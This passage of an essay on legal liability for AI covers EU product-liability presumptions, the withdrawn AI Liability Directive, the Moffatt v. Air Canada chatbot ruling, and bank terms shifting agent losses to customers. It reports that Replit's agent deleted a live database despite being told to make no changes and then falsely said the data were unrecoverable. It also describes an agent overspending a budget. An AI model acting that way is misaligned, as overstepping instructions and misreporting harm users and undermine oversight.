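Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which according to the recitals can include lapses of concentration, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This weakens, but doesn't remove, the defence that the manual told Ruth to watch the road. The recitals cover only misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and a court might not extend that to reading messages at a junction.

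Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the recitals, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. It therefore has to pay even where Matthias would find nobody to blame.

### Disclosure and presumptions

Article 9 gives European victims a right to evidence. Once Paul has shown that his claim is plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant material, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who attends a hearing, and can require the maker to present technical evidence in an understandable form. According to the recitals, the maker may have to compile evidence it already has into new documents. The recitals do not mention new experiments, so it is unclear whether Paul could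 make the maker run a replay for him.

Paul still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 lets him rely on several presumptions. The maker can rebut any of them.

| What has been established | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
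| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The disclosure presumption might have changed the dispute over Tesla's missing snapshot in the Key Largo case, because it applies even if the maker did not wilfully withhold the data. A European court could have presumed a defect while the data were missing, though the directive doesn't settle what happens if the victim later finds the data.

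The recitals state that a product counts as breaking a safety rule if it lacks logging equipment required by law, so a maker can't improve its position in court by leaving that equipment out.

"Obvious malfunction" is harder to apply to driver assistance than to the recitals' example of an exploding glass bottle. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, that killed Stephen Field, 82. Tesla's data confirm that Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. If a company sells a system as able to stop at signs and it drives through one, the failure looks much like the bottle's. If the system was only supposed to keep the car in its lane and hold its speed, it may have worked as its engineers intended. Whether the presumption applies could therefore depend on the version of the system, which is one of the fields that makers can withhold.

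The last presumption deals most directly with opacity. The recitals list machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty, along with causal links that a victim could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Paul would have to show that a defect was likely, but he would not have to explain those workings or why they make his case hard to prove. This considerably lowers the standard of proof in many European countries, where a judge otherwise needs a high degree of certainty. Americans might gain much less, because in civil cases they need only show that something is more likely than not.

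Once the court presumes a defect, the maker has to show that the car was safe enough, and it can't do that by pointing out that nobody understands the network. The presumption gives makers a reason to keep good logs and test thoroughly, because both would help them show that a car was safe enough.

The presumptions don't settle how safe the car had to be. Suppose the network detects 999,999 of every million cyclists in similar light, and human drivers do much worse. Paul's lawyer would argue that people expect a car not to drive into someone in plain view. The maker would argue that no system is perfect and that the public can expect only a very low rate of failure. Under Article 7, the existence of a better product does not by itself make the car defective, but the article doesn't specify whether courts should compare the car with a human driver, rival systems or perfection. The required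 level of safety will probably be the main argument in cases about driverless cars, and better evidence about one crash won't resolve it.

### What the maker can say in its defence

Under Article 11, a maker can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence is largely unavailable for software. A company that still controls the software, for example because it can send updates, remains liable for defects in it, including those caused by a faulty update or the lack of an update needed for safety.

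A maker can also argue that the defect was impossible to discover, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the maker controlled the product. Opacity alone does not establish this defence, because a company can discover a failure without being able to explain it. If tests at dusk would have shown that the network often misses cyclists, the defence fails, even if nobody can explain why it misses them. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, even if the maker did not have it. The defence is stronger when a failure depends on a combination of conditions so rare that no reasonable programme of tests would have found it. Countries may abolish the defence for particular kinds of product if they can show that the public interest requires this, and some already do without it.

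### Key Largo under Article 13

In Florida, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the $129 million in compensation. Article 13 bars courts from reducing a maker's liability because a third party also helped cause the damage. The driver, George McGee, was a third party in relation to the bystanders who sued, so under that rule his role would not have reduced what Tesla owed them.

| | Florida verdict | Same facts under Article 13 |
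|---|---|---|
| Compensation Tesla owes the victims | $42.57 million | $129 million |
| McGee's 67% share | Not Tesla's debt | Tesla pays it, then may try to recover $86.43 million from him |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | None under the directive |
| Tesla's bill before any recovery | $242.57 million | $129 million |

National law would decide whether Tesla could recover anything from McGee, and few drivers have $86 million. The risk that the driver can't pay therefore moves from the victims to the company. European courts usually award far less for pain and grief than American juries do, so the dollar figures only illustrate how the rule works.

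The victims would still have to establish a defect, possibly with the help of a presumption. If they failed, Tesla would owe nothing under the directive. If a defect in the car was found to have contributed even slightly to the harm, Tesla would owe the full amount, so companies would probably fight hard over whether there was a defect at all. If McGee himself had been injured and sued, the court could have reduced his compensation under Article 13 because of his own fault, perhaps to nothing.

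### Inferring a defect in American courts

American courts were inferring negligence from accidents long before the directive. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and the Supreme Court of California let the jury infer that the company had been negligent, although she could not say what it had done wrong. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself".

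Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a jury may infer a defect without knowing what it was if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. This rule is often called the malfunction doctrine. Florida courts have accepted a similar inference since a 1981 case about a clothes dryer and a fire.

Judges have applied this reasoning to software. In 2013 a federal judge in California ruled that a jury could hear a claim that a Toyota Camry had accelerated on its own, even though the plaintiff's experts could not identify the exact fault. The ruling is encouraging for people harmed by learned systems, which may contain no faulty line of code.

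The doctrine suits a driverless taxi much better than driver assistance. If an empty taxi hits a parked car in clear weather, there are few explanations other than a defect. In Key Largo, Tesla could blame the driver, so the plaintiffs did better by challenging its design choices.

The inference is also weaker than the European presumption. An American jury may decline to draw it, whereas a European court must presume a defect once the conditions are met, unless the maker rebuts the presumption.

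### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for negligence and other claims based on fault. According to EUbusiness, it would have let companies as well as individuals claim against anyone whose fault influenced the AI system, for any damage that national law recognises, including discrimination. A bank that used a network carelessly could have been sued, as could the company that built it.

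Opacity makes such claims particularly hard because the victim has to connect a person's carelessness to the system's output, and then the output to the harm. According to the proposal's recitals, reproduced by EU Monitor, this could be excessively difficult or even impossible. The proposal would therefore have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume the causal link. A breach of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would have helped to trigger these rules, according to the European Commission.

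Suppose a bank never checks its credit network for bias, and the network rejects a woman's loan application because of her ethnic origin. She has no claim under the product directive. Under the withdrawn proposal, she could have shown that the bank broke a duty of care and asked the court to presume that this led to the rejection. The proposal might not have helped her, though, if a loan officer had made the decision. cep, a European policy think tank, points out that the proposal excluded cases in which AI merely supplied information for a decision. It also left each country to define fault and causation.

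According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the Commission withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it had concluded that governments were unlikely to agree on it. That December the European Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court.

### Should Europe bring it back?

The European Parliament returned to the question on 22 October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had accessed other organisations' systems. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger: if one exploded in someone's house, people would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability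 rules*).

Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook and that it is falling behind American and Chinese developers. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but national governments were very reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the new product directive already cover some aspects of liability (Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

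Kokalari overlooks the difference between punishing a company and compensating its victims. Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the AI Act, notes that victims receive nothing from fines under the Act. Parts of the Act are also not yet in force. But van Sparrentak's charger is a poor example for her side, because product liability covers products that explode and damage a home, and the new directive extends that protection to software.

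Under Article 11 of the product directive, a maker has a defence if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Someone harmed while a system is being tested may therefore have to prove fault under national law. Businesses that suffer losses may also have to do so, because only natural persons can claim under the directive.

The centre-right is also divided. Axel Voss, a German conservative who had led Parliament's work on the proposal, called in the October debate for an international inspection system with mandatory tests and liability requirements. Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that, in an earlier debate, Voss defended the directive as a way to bring together 27 national liability laws but said he would consider dropping it if it brought no added value. A new proposal would need the support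 of the governments that resisted the old one, and nothing Síkela said suggests they have changed their minds.

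## Who pays when a lay user's chatbot or AI agent causes a loss

When a chatbot gives bad advice or an AI agent makes a mistaken payment, the user loses money or data, but people are rarely injured. The user has often accepted a company's terms without reading them. Interpretable models are not an option here, because nobody can follow the whole calculation inside a language model. The dispute is therefore about whether the user should have supervised the system or a company should be liable for the loss.

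### A bereavement fare from Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt booked a return trip from Vancouver to Toronto and applied for the lower rate within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

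In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on a page the chatbot had linked to. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or double-check one against the other.

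He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. (The two fares add up to C$10 more than the total he used, so the damages were probably C$10 too low.)

Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that it may not have used AI at all. The tribunal did not need to know, because it could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's own page. But the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that it had taken reasonable care. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, and lost that argument only because it had not supplied a copy of them. A better-prepared company might win on the same facts. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as a modest extension of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The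 ruling does not bind other courts.

If Ruth, the florist, puts a chatbot on her shop's website and it promises a customer a refund, she is in Air Canada's position. She may understand the model no better than the customer does. She could try to recover the money from the chatbot's supplier, but suppliers' terms usually limit what they owe. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, capped its liability for most users outside Europe at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year.

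### Do people check what an organisation's chatbot tells them?

Rivers thought it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot. It is still unclear how readily customers in general accept a chatbot's answers without checking them, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (June 2026), a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin of 18 studies of people using AI systems that sometimes make things up. They separate suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and acting on it, since a person may suspect an error but never check, or check and still miss it.

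A general warning that the AI can make mistakes is the easiest remedy for a company to add, but it had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, such a warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Cited sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, apparently because they made checking easier, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising. An airline, for example, might put a note beside the answer: "This assistant often gets refund rules wrong. Check the fare page before you book."

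A model that performs well alone may not produce good results for its users. In one study in the review, 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources.

Few of the review's 18 studies tested a real organisation's chatbot, and most measured whether people acted on an answer but not whether they had checked it. The review also includes the meal and maze experiments described earlier, so its evidence is only partly new. Still, it gives companies little reason to think a disclaimer at the bottom of the chat window will make customers careful, especially when the companies advertise the system as reliable.

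### An agent with the bank login

AI agents act as well as advise. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from an American banking trade group, distinguishes them from ordinary automatic payments because the user sets a broad goal and the software chooses what to buy and pays for it. Suppose Ruth gives an agent the login to her personal bank account and tells it to buy a laptop for under $500. It buys one for $3,000.

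Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026) reports that Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, announced on 13 October 2026 that the bank was blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts. Reports differ on how firmly the bank warned customers about losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank warned that losses would fall on customers who gave an agent their login, while a social media post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026) says Dimon cautioned only that responsibility "could shift".

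Under JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (version of 18 March 2026), the bank treats an agent's actions "as if they were taken by you personally" and has no duty to check whether the customer authorised them. The customer must monitor the agent and is responsible if it misinterprets her instructions, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. The bank also disclaims responsibility for the agent's "lack of transparency", which leaves the risk of opacity with the lay operator, the party least able to reduce it.

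Other banks have adopted similar terms. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi now treats everything an agent does as the customer's act, even if someone hacks the agent. PNC and Citizens made comparable changes, and Wells Fargo scheduled its change for 24 November.

It is unclear how often agents cause such losses. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents in customers' accounts had apparently exceeded their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify this.

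### What American law adds to the terms

Federal law limits how much customers can lose when someone takes money from their account without permission, and customers cannot waive those rights. The bank has to prove that a payment was authorised. But the Consumer Bankers Association explains that the limits may not apply when a customer gave someone else the means of access and that person did more than the customer allowed.

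| How the $3,000 left Ruth's account | The most she might lose |
|---|---|
| A thief used her login, and she reported it within two days of finding out | $50 |
| A thief used her login, and she reported it later, but within 60 days | $500 |
| Her agent exceeded its instructions | Possibly all $3,000 |
| A hacker took over her agent | Unsettled |

Ruth could argue that software is not a "person" to whom she gave access. The bank would answer that a company runs the agent, and the law treats a company as a person. If she tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission, later payments count as unauthorised. If the agent used her shop's account, these protections don't apply, because they cover only personal accounts.

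Credit cardholders are liable for at most $50 of unauthorised charges, but this limit doesn't apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to do so. It is unclear whether that exception covers an AI agent. The card networks voluntarily reduce cardholders' liability for unauthorised payments to zero. An agent that looks for the lowest fees might instead pay in cryptocurrency, which may lack these protections.

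Agency law, which governs people who act for others, would help Ruth more if the agent were human. A person who ignored a $500 limit when buying for her could owe her the difference, and would generally have to disclose any commission from the shop. Software can't have legal duties, so she would have to persuade a court to place those duties on its provider. She may still have to pay the shop, because most American states have a law under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms.

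She could also accuse the provider of deceptive practices if it advertised that its agent keeps to a budget. But providers often require private arbitration and forbid customers to sue as a group, which makes a $2,500 claim hard to pursue. JPMorgan's agreement contains both terms, though customers can opt out of arbitration within 60 days or go to small-claims court, as Moffatt did.

### Deleted data and lost money

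In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor rather than a programmer, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes software from plain-English instructions. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. He restored the database himself after the agent wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised a refund at the company's expense, but Lemkin still bore the loss of his time. The company also began to separate test databases from live ones, a precaution it could take once for all its customers, most of whom would not have known to ask for it.

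If the records had been lost for good, the European Union's new product liability directive would not have helped someone in Lemkin's position. Ruth could claim under it for family photographs that a defective agent deleted, but not for data she used professionally, such as her shop's order book. A contact list that mixes friends and customers also seems to be excluded, although a damaged laptop with the same mixed use would be covered.

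Where the directive does apply, the provider can't use its terms to avoid liability, but a court may reduce the compensation if Ruth was careless, perhaps by approving the deletion. Free open-source agents that volunteers develop outside any business are exempt.

The extra $2,500 for the laptop is a purely financial loss, so the directive does not cover it. Ruth would have to rely on contract law or prove that someone was at fault, without the help the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have given her. European consumer law allows courts to strike out unfair terms in standard contracts, which could defeat a clause like JPMorgan's.

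### One-line requests for approval

A company can keep the user in charge by making the agent ask before it acts. Bank of America thinks a human should approve money leaving an account, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital let customers trade through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Hong reports that customers had to approve the trades and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

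How well this works depends on what information the request contains. "Pay $3,000 to Northside Computers?" makes the mistake obvious to anyone who remembers setting a $500 limit. "Pay $480 to Northside Computers?" doesn't show whether the shop is genuine or the laptop is any good. A request to "clean up drive D" is worse, since a lay user can't tell which files would be deleted or whether she could recover them.

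Frequent requests also give her little reason to check each one. Suppose the agent asks for approval 40 times a day, one request in 1,000 is a mistake, and a mistake costs $100. Careful checking saves an average of ten cents per request. If each check takes a minute, most people will soon click "yes" without reading, and a mistake will get through about every 25 days. If the agent asks only about payments of $2,000 or more, the same error rate makes each check worth at least $2, and she gets few enough requests to read them properly.

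Habit makes the problem worse, much as automation complacency does for drivers. In a 2015 brain-imaging study by Bonnie Anderson and colleagues, activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a computer security warning, but dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing. The effect may be weaker for an agent's requests, which vary more than a standard warning.

If Ruth approves an action without reading the request, her approval hardly protects her, but it gives the company a record that she agreed. Limits that don't depend on her attention would protect her better. A bank that enforced a $500 cap would have stopped the purchase, and an agent that kept deleted files in a recycling bin for 30 days would make most deletions harmless.

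### Should the user bear the risk?

The banks have a reasonable case for not paying. A bank receives a valid login and an instruction to pay. It did not choose the agent and can't see what the customer told the agent to do. If it had to refund every mistake, some customers would blame their agents for purchases they regretted, and the bank would pass the cost on to its other customers.

These are reasons not to make the bank pay, but they don't show that Ruth should pay instead of the agent's provider. Providers can argue that only the user knows what she meant by "a good laptop", and that she decided how much access to give. They might also withdraw cheap agents if they had to cover unlimited losses. These arguments are persuasive when the instructions are vague or the user has switched off a safeguard, but much weaker when the agent's log shows a limit of $500 followed by a payment of $3,000.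 The provider can test for that failure before release, and Ruth can prove it without anyone explaining how the network works.

Even the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, warns that agents' mistakes could be costly for consumers. It reports that participants at its 2025 symposium, including consumer advocates, banks and AI developers, doubted that customers could negotiate better terms or that many could sue over small losses. It expects no quick change in the law and suggests that the industry write its own rules, as the card networks did. Those networks charge merchants fees that help pay for cardholders' protection, so someone would have to fund similar protection for people who use agents.

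California is examining whether big banks' terms unfairly shift losses caused by AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). If the state forced the banks to drop these terms, Ruth's bank might have to bear her loss, though it did not build the agent either.
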